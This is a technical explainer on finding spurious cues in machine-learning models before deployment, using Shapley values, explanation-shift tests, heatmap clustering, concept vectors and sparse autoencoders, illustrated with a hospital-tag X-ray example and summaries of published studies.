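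Sⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × [v(T and j) − v(T)]

Here p is the number of features, T runs over every set of features without j, and v(T) is the average prediction when the features in T have this case's values and the others vary. The Shapley values for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. Calculating them exactly can be slow because p features form 2ᵖ sets, but fast algorithms exist for models made of trees.

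For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to Sⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ), where aⱼ is the feature's weight. If each year of age adds 0.03 to the log-odds and the mean age is 50, age contributes 0.6 for a 70-year-old patient and −0.6 for a 30-year-old.

A Shapley value explains one case. To explain the whole model, reviewers average the values across a data set, usually ignoring their signs so that positive and negative values don't cancel. This ranks the features as permutation importance does, but by their effect on the model's output instead of its error. The method needs no labels, and it gives the hospital tag the same score in regions A and B.

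Software differs in how it varies the hidden features. In the marginal version they vary independently of the known ones, and in the conditional version they follow the correlations in the data. The choice affects whether a spurious cue stands out. Suppose the tag model outputs 95% for an X-ray with a tag and 5% for one without. The average is 50%, so a tagged X-ray has 45 points to divide. The marginal version assigns all 45 to the tag. In region A, the lung sign and the tag agree in 77% of patients, so knowing the sign helps to predict the tag. For a patient with both, the conditional version therefore assigns about 12 points to the sign and 33 to the tag, although the model ignores the sign. A reviewer looking for spurious cues should use the marginal version, even though it includes unrealistic combinations of features.

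*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that Shapley values can credit irrelevant features even when all features are independent. In its example, the model uses X₁ and X₂ when X₆ is at most zero, and X₃ and X₄ when X₆ is above zero. For a case with X₆ below zero, X₃ and X₄ have no effect on the prediction. They still get credit in proportion to how often X₆ is above zero in the reference data, because the calculation includes feature sets that leave out X₆. If X₆ identified the hospital, predictions for patients at one hospital would appear to depend on measurements that the model uses only at the other.

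The proposed remedy, R-LOCO, trains one model with all the features and then one more for each feature left out, and records how much worse each case's prediction becomes. It then groups cases with similar results and reports the average for each group. R-LOCO needs labelled data. It measures how much a feature adds beyond what the other features can provide, which is not the same as how much the original model uses it.

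### Imitating the model with a few rules

A surrogate model is a simple model that a reviewer can read to see roughly how a complex model behaves. It is usually a small decision tree fitted to the complex model's outputs on many cases. Its fidelity is the share of new cases for which the two models give the same answer, whereas accuracy compares a model's answers with the truth.

*Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2021) uses decision trees of at most three levels to summarise random forests that predict personality traits from the bank transactions of 6,408 people in the United States. According to one rule, the model classes someone as highly conscientious if more than 0.4% of their transactions go through the payment app Square Cash and more than 0.3% are for beauty products. The trees' fidelity to the models ranged from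 72% to 82% across the five traits, compared with 56% to 61% for random explanations.

The rules were useful for judging transfer because they exposed two risks that no test on the original data would have revealed. Ramon and colleagues point out that a payment app may start with a particular kind of user and then spread, after which a rule based on the app stops working. They also warn that some behaviour is specific to one area, so a model that gives it a large weight may be of little use elsewhere.

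But a fidelity of about 80% leaves one prediction in five unexplained. The rules for extraversion matched only 45% of the people the model had classed as highly extraverted. A spurious rule could account for many of the other 55%. Even a surrogate with a fidelity of 98% could miss a cue that affects 2% of cases.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity without using the feature the model relies on. Suppose nobody recorded the hospital tag as a feature, so the surrogate can use only the lung sign. The rule "if the sign is present, predict disease" then matches the tag model in 77% of patients in region A, a fidelity in the same range as those above. A reviewer would see a medically sound rule and approve a model that ignores the sign completely. Measuring fidelity again on inputs from region B, which requires no labels, would reveal the problem, because the rule matches the model in only 50%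 of patients there.

### The explanation-shift test

Comparing a model's explanations in two regions could show whether it relies on different features there. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turned this idea into a test that needs only the trained model, some test cases from region A and unlabelled cases from region B:

1. Compute the Shapley values of every case from both regions, using the same model.
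2. Replace each case with its list of Shapley values, and mark it as coming from A or B.
3. Train a simple classifier on half of these lists to tell A from B.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC on the other half.

An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the regions apart, so the features contribute to the predictions in much the same way in both. If the AUC is clearly higher, the classifier's weights show which contributions differ.

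The linear formula Sⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ) shows why comparing Shapley values can be better than comparing the raw inputs. Hospitals differ in many measurements, most of which the model may not use. A feature that the model ignores has aⱼ = 0, so its Shapley value is zero in both regions however much the feature changes. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this by adding 1 to every value of an irrelevant feature, which clearly changed the inputs but not the predictions or the Shapley values.

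Comparing only the predictions can also miss changes. Take the model f = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2 in region A, and the ranges swapped in region B. The predictions have the same distribution in both regions, but the contribution of x₁ runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in A and from 0.5 to 1.5 in B, so the classifier can separate the regions almost perfectly.

In another of their examples, checks on single features also miss the difference between regions. Two features have the same bell-shaped distribution in both regions, but their correlation is 0 in A and 0.2 in B. The model uses boosted trees to predict a label equal to the product of the two features plus a little noise. With 50,000 cases per region, a standard statistical test found no difference in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but the p-values for the Shapley values were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The Shapley values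 differ because the model multiplies the features and each is credited with half of the product, which averages 0 in A and 0.1 in B.

This works only because the model combines the features. In a linear model, each Shapley value depends only on its own feature, so a change in correlation would not alter the distribution of any individual value. Mougan and colleagues argue that a linear model would also reveal the change, but their derivation uses the conditional version of Shapley values and recalculates the correlations for each region.

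For a realistic test, they trained models on 2014 US census data from California and compared them with every state and Puerto Rico in 2018.

| Prediction task | Explanations differed most in | Main features behind the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | Puerto Rico | Citizenship |
| Being employed | Puerto Rico (every state had an AUC below 0.60) | Citizenship, military service |
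| Income above $50,000 | Kansas | Place of birth, race, weekly working hours |
| Same address as a year earlier | Puerto Rico (every state had an AUC below 0.70) | Citizenship |

California in 2018 was the closest match for both commuting and income. The ranking of the states depended on the task, which comparing the populations alone could not have shown.

The features in the last column still need interpretation. The census has a separate citizenship code for people born in Puerto Rico, and few Californians have it, so the difference may come from how the census records birthplace rather than from commuting. The difference is still worth knowing about before release, because the model had few training examples with that code.

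### Why a changed relation to the label stays hidden

A Shapley value depends on the model, the case's inputs and the reference data, but not on the label. The explanation-shift test uses the same model and reference data for both regions, so if the inputs have the same joint distribution in A and B, the Shapley values do too. Even the best possible classifier would then have an AUC of 0.5, however much the relation between inputs and label differed between the regions. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this kind of change, known as concept shift.

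The tag model has this problem. In both regions, half the X-rays have a tag, so the tag contributes +45 points for half the patients and −45 for the rest. The lung sign contributes nothing. The test has an AUC of 0.5, even though the model's accuracy falls from 95% in A to 50% in B. The inputs do differ slightly between the regions, since the sign and the tag agree in 77% of patients in A and 50% in B. But the model ignores the sign, so its Shapley values don't reflect this difference.

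The test can also give a high AUC when nothing is wrong. If patients in B are older, the contributions of age will be larger there, but the predictions may still be right. A high AUC is therefore a reason to collect labels in B, though a low AUC does not make them unnecessary.

A newer method has the same blind spot. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's average prediction differs between two datasets. It uses a decision tree to divide the cases into subgroups, then uses Shapley values to divide the change in the average among the changes in subgroup sizes. In one example, a model predicted house prices that were on average $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of the difference arose because more of the houses in high-income areas had over six rooms, and fewer of those large houses had more than one bedroom.

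A neural network has to be summarised with a surrogate tree, which is trained to imitate the network's predictions. For a diabetes model, an ordinary surrogate tree left 73% of the change in the average prediction between two data sets unexplained. Bewley and colleagues cut this to 8.1% by growing the tree so that the network's average prediction within each subgroup would be nearly the same in both data sets. Over 250 shifts between US states and years, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. A hospital whose disease alerts double after it adopts a model could use this method to find out which patients account for the increase. But the method uses only inputs and predictions, and the tag model's average prediction is 50% in both regions, so there would be no change to explain.

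Permutation importance uses labels, and in the tag example it fell from 45 points in A to zero in B. A team with labels from B would notice the fall in accuracy first, and could then use the importance scores to find which feature had stopped working.

### Fitting a model in each region

With labels from both regions, a team can also fit a separate model in each and compare what the two have learned. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can detect a change that doesn't appear in the inputs or the labels taken separately. The paper fits two models to the same inputs, one with labels based on X₁²X₂ and the other with labels based on X₁X₂². The inputs, labels and predictions had the same distributions in both cases, but the Shapley values of the two models differed clearly.

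In the X-ray example, the team could fit a logistic regression in each region. Each weight is the amount by which the log-odds of disease rise when the feature is present:

| Feature | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|
| Lung sign | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Hospital tag | 5.89 | 0 |

The sign has the same meaning in both regions, but the tag is informative only in A. The comparison would work equally well if the disease were rarer in B, because that would change the baseline but not the weights. For more complicated models, the team can compare shape functions or accumulated local effects. A curve that rises in one region and falls in the other is the clearest warning. A curve that levels off at a different point in each region may only mean that the model needs recalibrating. Curves are comparable only over values that occur in both regions, because elsewhere at least one model is extrapolating.

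The weights in the table are exact, but a real team would have to estimate them. With 100 labelled patients in B, half of them sick, the estimate for the tag would have a standard error of about 0.5. The estimate would usually fall between −1 and 1, so the team could safely distinguish it from 5.89. Most cues are weaker than this one. A feature that half the patients have and that multiplies the odds of disease by 1.5 in both regions has a true weight of 0.41. If it is the only feature in the regression and each region has 100 patients, the estimate in a given region has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. The two regions show opposite signs about 26% of the time, even though the true weight is the same in both. With 1,000 patients per region, the chance of opposite signs falls to about 0.1%.

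Comparing many features is likely to produce false alarms. If a team compares 50 features that don't differ between regions and uses the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one apparent difference is about 92%, assuming the features are independent. Some models also differ for reasons unrelated to the region. Chang and colleagues found that equally accurate models of the same COMPAS cases can weight correlated features differently.

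To control for both problems, the team pools the labelled cases, divides them at random into two artificial regions of the same sizes as A and B, fits a model in each and measures how far apart the curves are. It repeats this a few hundred times. If the difference between the real regions is no larger than most of the differences between artificial regions, sampling noise could explain it.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*, studied how well 779 communities in two districts of Beijing had coped with the floods of July 2023. They fitted a separate random forest for each community, using its 50 nearest neighbours. On held-out communities, these local models explained 74% of the variance, compared with about 30% for a single forest. Relationships that were positive overall could be absent or reversed locally. When the researchers plotted the local explanations together,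 the points were too scattered to show a clear pattern, so they had to group the communities by how urban they were. In the most urban group, rain lowered the predicted resilience only above roughly 500 mm. In the least urban group, it did so at every level.

Zhao and colleagues also report that a community's Shapley values resembled its neighbours' much less than its features did, with the measure of similarity falling by 66% on average. They conclude that the causes of resilience vary more from place to place than the conditions do. Their method would probably produce some of this fall anyway. It compares each community with its local average, so in the linear case the Shapley value is aⱼ(xⱼ − local meanⱼ). Subtracting the local mean removes most of what neighbours have in common, even if the weight aⱼ is the same everywhere. Noise from fitting forests to 50 cases would lower the similarity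 further. The artificial-regions control described above, adapted to neighbourhoods, could show how much of the variation is real.

### When location is itself an input

Models for maps often use coordinates as features. A model can then learn that one neighbourhood is expensive without learning why, and that rule is useless in another city. Ordinary methods treat latitude and longitude as separate features, although neither means much without the other.

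Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Geo-SMILE*, test location separately from the ordinary features. In one set of runs, they replace random subsets of the ordinary features with their medians and keep the coordinates fixed. In the other, they keep the ordinary features and move randomly chosen areas to other areas' coordinates. They fit a linear surrogate to each set. The second surrogate gives each area a score for how much the model's average prediction depends on that area's location.

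The researchers tried this on models of crime in Hull, house prices in Seattle and ride-hailing in Chicago. On new combinations of changes, the surrogates explained 91% to 99% of the variation in the models' responses to changed features, and 84% to 91% of the variation in their responses to moved areas. These figures apply only to the changes the researchers chose. Moving an area also creates unrealistic cases, such as a city-centre housing mix at a suburb's coordinates.

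Hull was the only city with an outside check. A local expert had named the ten features and marked the 58 areas, out of 168, that seemed most relevant to crime. Seven of the model's top ten features were also on the expert's list, and 16 of the 20 areas with the highest location scores were among the areas the expert had marked. Across all 168 areas, however, the location scores separated marked from unmarked areas with an AUC of only 0.60.

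Mohammadi and Aslansefat also trained the Hull model without coordinates, and it performed equally well, explaining 89.57% of the variance compared with 89.52% when they were included. The model's dependence on location therefore adds no accuracy, even though the map of location scores looks detailed and broadly fits the expert's view. A team planning to use the model in another city could remove the coordinates before release without losing accuracy in Hull.

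## Searching image, text and audio models for cues nobody has named

In an image model, the same input pixel can show part of a lung in one X-ray and a hospital tag in the next, so an importance score for that pixel means little. Scores for single words have a similar problem, because a text model may react to sentence length or a repeated phrase. For these models, a reviewer first has to find out what the model responds to and then name it.

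### Clustering heatmaps

A heatmap shows which parts of an image raised or lowered the model's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to make one, starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing it among neurons in proportion to their contributions. If the score is 8 and one neuron in the last hidden layer supplied three quarters of it, that neuron receives 6 points of relevance and the others in the layer share the remaining 2. Each neuron's points are then divided in the same way among the neurons that feed it, until all 8 points lie on the pixels.

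A handful of heatmaps can easily miss a cue that only some images contain. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps of a whole data set into groups. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

1. Make a heatmap hᵢ for every image.
2. Score how similar each heatmap is to its nearest neighbours, using sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Set all other similarities to zero.
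3. Treat the heatmaps as a network with links of these strengths, and use the first few eigenvectors of the network's matrix as coordinates. Heatmaps with strong links between them get similar coordinates.
4. Plot the coordinates or run a clustering algorithm on them.
5. Look at the images in each cluster and work out what the model was using.

The output is a set of unnamed groups, so a person has to name each one and decide whether it reflects an acceptable way of reaching the answer.

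The horse model that relied on a copyright tag is the classic case. For horse pictures with the tag, the heatmaps highlight the corner where it appears, so they form a cluster separate from those of other horse pictures. A reviewer who opens that cluster sees the tag in picture after picture. Clustering helps most with cues like this one, which the model uses for only some images. If the model used the tag for every image, almost any single heatmap would reveal it.

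A cue such as a colour cast covers the whole image, so a heatmap of the pixels can't separate it from the shapes underneath. SpRAy can separate them by clustering images by the relevance of neurons in a deeper layer, where different neurons may respond to colour and shape. Reviewers can't see the cue directly in these relevance scores, so they have to infer it from the images in each cluster.

### Five cues that the researchers knew in advance

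Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image data sets with known spurious cues. For each of four, they built a 1,000-image version in which the cue matched the label in 98% of images. That left ten images in each of the two minority groups, where the cue does not match the label. The fifth, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles and a natural imbalance.

In the table, group accuracy is the accuracy on test images, averaged over the four combinations of label and cue. The last column gives the share of SpRAy's cue labels that were correct in the worst of the four groups.

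| Data set | Spurious cue | Validation accuracy | Group accuracy | SpRAy labels right in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 82% |
| Smiling faces | Strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 20% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | No usable labels |
| Breast cancer tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | No usable labels for one class |
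| Follicles | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 63% |

The cancer data set has the same problem as the hospital tag example, but with real images. One hospital's slides are pinker and the other's are more purple. A model with 99% validation accuracy fell close to chance once colour was no longer correlated with disease.

SpRAy worked well only on the synthetic squares. For the smiling faces, only six of the 30 images it put into one minority group belonged there. Even to get these results, the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on plots of the coordinates, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. They also had to try many settings, and the choice of layer mattered most. They knew what cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

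These were hard conditions, and a release team with thousands of examples from each group might do better. In two of the failures in the table, SpRAy still found patterns that a release team would want to know about. In the cancer images, it grouped slides by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the hair data, it grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both as distractions because they were looking for other cues. They did not test whether the models' predictions depended on the bar or the background, so a release team would have to do that next.

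The study also covers a method that doesn't need clusters, in which an image generator changes a picture as little as possible until the model's answer flips. An expert then judges whether the true answer has changed too. If the change makes a face smile, the model was using the mouth, but if it only strengthens a watermark, the model was using the watermark. The share of flips that the expert agrees with is a rough score for the model.

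Delzer and Bender added the rejected pictures to the training data with their true labels and retrained the last layer. Group accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares and from 55.3% to 78.7% on the cancer images. This gave the best group accuracy in six of the nine versions of the data sets, but it changed nothing on a cancer version with a weaker correlation. A model trained on unbiased data took the place of the expert, and a real team would not have such a model. Bender helped develop the method, so a test by another group would be useful.

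### Using a box or a suspected attribute

Some automatic checks avoid clustering by requiring more information at the start. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes drawn around the object in each picture. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, here 196, and can still run if one is missing. The researchers remove each patch in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. A second version compares the largest falls instead of the averages.

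The choice of version matters for small cues. Suppose the lungs fill 96 patches of an X-ray and the hospital tag fills one of the other 100. Removing the tag lowers the model's confidence by 0.40, removing any lung patch lowers it by 0.01, and removing any other patch has no effect. The average fall is 0.004 outside the box and 0.01 inside it, so the ratio of averages is 0.4 and the model passes. The ratio of the largest falls is 40. Neither version can find a cue inside the box. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that fills many patches, such as water behind a bird, because the rest of the water remains.

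In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare heatmaps from three models: the one under review, one that predicts a suspected attribute, and one trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute. If the reviewed model's heatmap resembles the attribute model's in ways that the balanced model's does not, the reviewed model is probably using regions associated with the attribute. The method then groups images with similar patterns, which can reveal several shortcuts in one data set. It suits a team that already suspects a particular attribute and has labels for it, but it will not identify an attribute that nobody has thought of.

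### Measuring the response to a named concept

A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's internal representation that stands for something a person has named, such as "hospital tag". Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018, along with TCAV, a procedure that uses them to test models.

The procedure splits the model at layer l. The lower part turns an image into a list of numbers a, the activations, and the upper part h turns those numbers into a score. The reviewer collects some images that contain the concept and some that don't, runs both sets through the lower part, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector v points at right angles to the boundary that this classifier draws, towards the images with the concept. The model's sensitivity to the concept is

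S = ∇h(a) · v

This is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move a little in the direction of the concept.

Suppose layer l outputs only two numbers, a₁ for the lung sign and a₂ for the tag, and the upper part of the network computes h = 0.1a₁ + 4a₂. The gradient of h is (0.1, 4). The tag's vector is (0, 1), so the sensitivity to the tag is 4. The lung sign's vector is (1, 0), so the sensitivity to the lung sign is 0.1. In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image, so TCAV reports the share of images in a class for which the sensitivity is positive.

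The reviewer has to choose the images carefully, because 95% of X-rays with a tag in region A come from sick patients. A classifier trained to separate tagged from untagged X-rays could therefore rely partly on signs of disease, and the vector would mix the tag with the disease. Delzer and Bender recommend using images from a single class, but only 25 of 500 sick patients in A have no tag, so the estimate depends heavily on those 25. Delzer and Bender also describe an alternative by Pahde and colleagues that is less sensitive to noise. It divides the covariance between the activations and the concept label by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no concept, this equals the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

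A linear classifier will find some direction even between two random sets of images, so a reviewer should repeat the procedure with random sets and compare the sensitivities. The reviewer can also remove the direction and see whether the model improves on the minority groups. Delzer and Bender did this by projecting every image's activations to a point with a neutral value for the cue, then doing some retraining where it helped. With correct cue labels, group accuracy rose in all nine versions of their data sets, and on the cancer images in the table it rose from 55.3% to 72.1%.

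TCAV needs examples of a concept, so a team can only test for a cue, such as hospital tags, that it already suspects. This makes TCAV a good way to settle whether a model uses a specific cue, but its value for finding unknown cues is limited by the list of concepts the team thought of.

### Reading cues from a classifier's weights

Another approach takes candidate cues from the training data and compares them with the model's weights. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind, developed as WASP and published as BEE at the ICLR conference in 2026. The method depends on a model such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. A photograph of a fire truck and the words "fire truck" get similar embeddings.

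1. Put a simple linear classifier on top of CLIP's image embeddings. Each class k has a weight vector wₖ, which starts as the embedding of the class's name.
2. Train the classifier. The vector for "fire truck" moves away from the name and towards whatever helps to recognise fire trucks in the training pictures.
3. Have a captioning model describe the training pictures, and extract key phrases from the captions.
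4. Use a language model and a dictionary of word relations to remove phrases that refer to any of the classes.
5. Score each remaining phrase c for each class, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

With M(c) as the phrase's embedding, the score is

sₖ(c) = wₖ · M(c) − min over all classes k′ of wₖ′ · M(c)

A phrase's score for a class is its similarity to that class minus its lowest similarity to any class. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the fire truck weights and its lowest similarity to any class is 0.05, it scores 0.25. If "street" has a similarity of 0.28 to the fire truck weights but its lowest is 0.24, it scores 0.04. The method sorts the scores and cuts the list where their curve bends most sharply, which leaves a short list of phrases for each class.

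BEE can find a cue even if the validation set has no picture in which that cue misleads the model, whereas methods that look for patterns in a model's mistakes need such a picture. ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, has few if any photographs of firemen standing next to a peafowl, for example. Păduraru and colleagues generated such pictures to test the words BEE had found, making 1,000 images per description and checking them by hand.

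| Picture shows | Added to the picture | Right without it | Right with it | Wrong class that BEE predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck (93.4%) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword (36.6%) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster (37.2%) |

The model chose "fire truck" for 93.4% of pictures without a fire truck. Adding a second subject to a picture could lower accuracy by itself, but it would not explain that choice. Other models trained on ImageNet made similar mistakes. A ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl next to firemen in 30.1% of pictures and a large vision transformer in 55.9%, although both were right every time without the firemen. The cue therefore seems to come from the ImageNet pictures and not from CLIP. These three cases are selected examples, so they show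 how much damage a cue can do but not how common such cues are.

To test the method without any counterexamples, Păduraru and colleagues removed all the minority groups from three standard data sets, so that, for instance, every waterbird in the training data appeared on water. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for being closer to BEE's words in one class than in another. On the waterbird pictures, accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. The same penalty with random irrelevant words gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right words. Worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3% on comments labelled as offensive or not, but only from 9.6% to 10.4% on hair colour.

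The researchers also tried BEE on notes from chest examinations, where the model had to predict whether the doctor had found anything wrong. BEE picked out "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" as cues for "no finding". Doctors who find a disease tend to name it, while those who find nothing often write that the examination showed no problems. When the researchers added "chest examination" to every note, the share of abnormal cases the model caught fell by 2.2%. This average effect was small, but when given a made-up sentence stating that both the examination and the radiograph had found disease, the model still classified it as "no finding".

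A release team needs little computing power to run BEE. Preparing the phrases for ImageNet took 12 hours on a single graphics card, and each further model took about two minutes. A person still has to read the lists, because some of the filter's results are questionable. For offensive comments, BEE's cues included "hate" and "troll", which many reviewers would consider relevant to the task.

BEE can find only cues that the captions mention. The captioning model in these experiments learned from everyday photographs, and it may well describe an X-ray without mentioning the tag in the corner. In that case, "tag" never becomes a candidate, however strongly the classifier relies on the tag. The team also needs a model that can embed both its kind of data and text about that data.

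### Taking internal representations apart

Sparse autoencoders look for candidates inside the model, without captions or a list of concepts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one by one rarely helps. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂z + b₂

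Here a is the list of activations, z holds the strengths of the features, which outnumber the activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction â close to a while allowing only a few features to be active at once, for example by minimising ‖a − â‖² + λΣzⱼ. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) shows how this can remove a cue. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Gender was therefore a perfect predictor, and no example in the data contradicted it. They identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, read the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 to zero had a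 large effect on a balanced test set:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The same procedure failed with ordinary neurons because the researchers could not tell what most of them represented. This is the strongest result for finding cues with sparse autoencoders, since it needed neither counterexamples nor extra labels. But the reviewers had built the data set and knew that gender was the problem, and the language model had only 70 million parameters.

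Later work has often replaced the reviewer with labels for the cue. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) splits the training images by whether the known cue is present, and removes the features that are more active on average when it is. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also selects the unwanted features automatically. It scores the removal as the share of the lost accuracy that it recovers:

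(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the biographies, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. These automated versions are useful for repairing a model or comparing autoencoders, but they don't help a team that hasn't yet identified the cue.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested on language models whether classifiers built from a few well-chosen sparse autoencoder features hold up better when the data change, as they might if those features isolate meaningful concepts. These classifiers often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations (a linear probe). The tests used eight data sets with shifted test data, for example with text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Using a language model to remove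 spurious-looking features raised the AUC on two of three tasks, but only by 0.024 and 0.052. Sparse autoencoders did reveal some spurious correlations in the data sets, but simple baselines gave similar results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests that differed from the training requests. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probes, which also need little compute, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

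Both studies asked whether sparse features make better detectors for something that already has a name. In *Position*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts but may be poor tools for acting on known ones. If they are right, the null results are less relevant to a release team, whose main problem is that it doesn't know the cue.

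There are other reasons to doubt the lists of features that sparse autoencoders produce. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, while explaining about 71% of the variance. A team could therefore have an autoencoder that reconstructs activations reasonably well but lacks a feature for the cue. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights often get similar quality scores to those trained on real ones. So a high score for how well people or programs can describe the features doesn't show that the model learned anything corresponding to them.

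Features are also hardest to name when a spurious cue closely tracks the label. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that responds to male doctors could stand for "doctor" or "male", and no example in the data can show which. Similarly, a feature that is active for tagged X-rays of sick patients could stand for the tag or the illness. To tell which, the reviewer needs a few inputs that have one without the other, such as an X-ray of a healthy patient with a tag added.

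A final obstacle is that training a good set of sparse autoencoders takes a lot of computing power. A team whose model doesn't already have a set would have to train one before starting the search.

### From explanations to a list of sounds

Newer pipelines automate much of the looking and naming. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, do for sound roughly what SpRAy does for images, except that the output is in words. Their pipeline needs only the classifier's outputs:

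1. Divide a clip into pieces of 100 milliseconds, silence different combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes.
2. Train a random forest to predict the output from the pattern of silenced pieces. Its importance scores show which moments mattered.
3. Silence everything except roughly the most important 10% of the clip.
4. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
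5. Give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and ask for five sounds that recur in this class and not in the others.
6. Keep a sound if at least three of the six audio models support it.

The researchers chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one model on target clips that contained the companion sound and another on clips without it. They then tested the first model on target clips with and without the companion. Each score in the table is the average of the model's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

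| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without | Companion-related output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The fall in the first four rows was statistically significant, so those models had probably learned the companion as a cue. The pipeline named three of the four cues correctly. For wind, it gave only the vague label "Continuous Sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to find out what the sound was. It did not report a clock for the dog model, which had not learned to rely on one. It also reported none of the companions for the models trained without them.

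The lists had no false alarms about the companion sounds, but they did include other unexpected sounds. For the applause model trained without laughter, the pipeline reported "Crowd Noise", "Beep" and "Explosion". Crowd noise may be a real cue, because 21 of the 30 applause clips had labels for crowd sounds. The beeps were probably bits of music that the silencing had cut short, and the explosions were probably applause that the audio models mislabeled. A reviewer would have to listen to clips to tell these cases apart. The pipeline also only lists sounds. It doesn't remove them from new clips to confirm that the prediction depends on them.

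### Confirming a cue by editing the text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds that confirmation for text. In its main example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the standard training data, the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word "never" appears, but a particular model may or may not use that pattern.

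UNMASK starts by showing a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asking for surface patterns that should not matter to the task. The language model must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains a negation. UNMASK then runs every pattern on 5,000 examples, tests which patterns are associated with a particular label, and repeats the test on examples it had set aside.

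It then looks at examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it. In the X-ray example, these would be the 25 patients out of 1,000 who are healthy but have a tag. The tag model predicts disease for all 25 and for none of the 475 healthy patients without a tag, so the screen would easily flag the tag. The screen can't work if the pattern never appears with another label, a situation BEE can handle.

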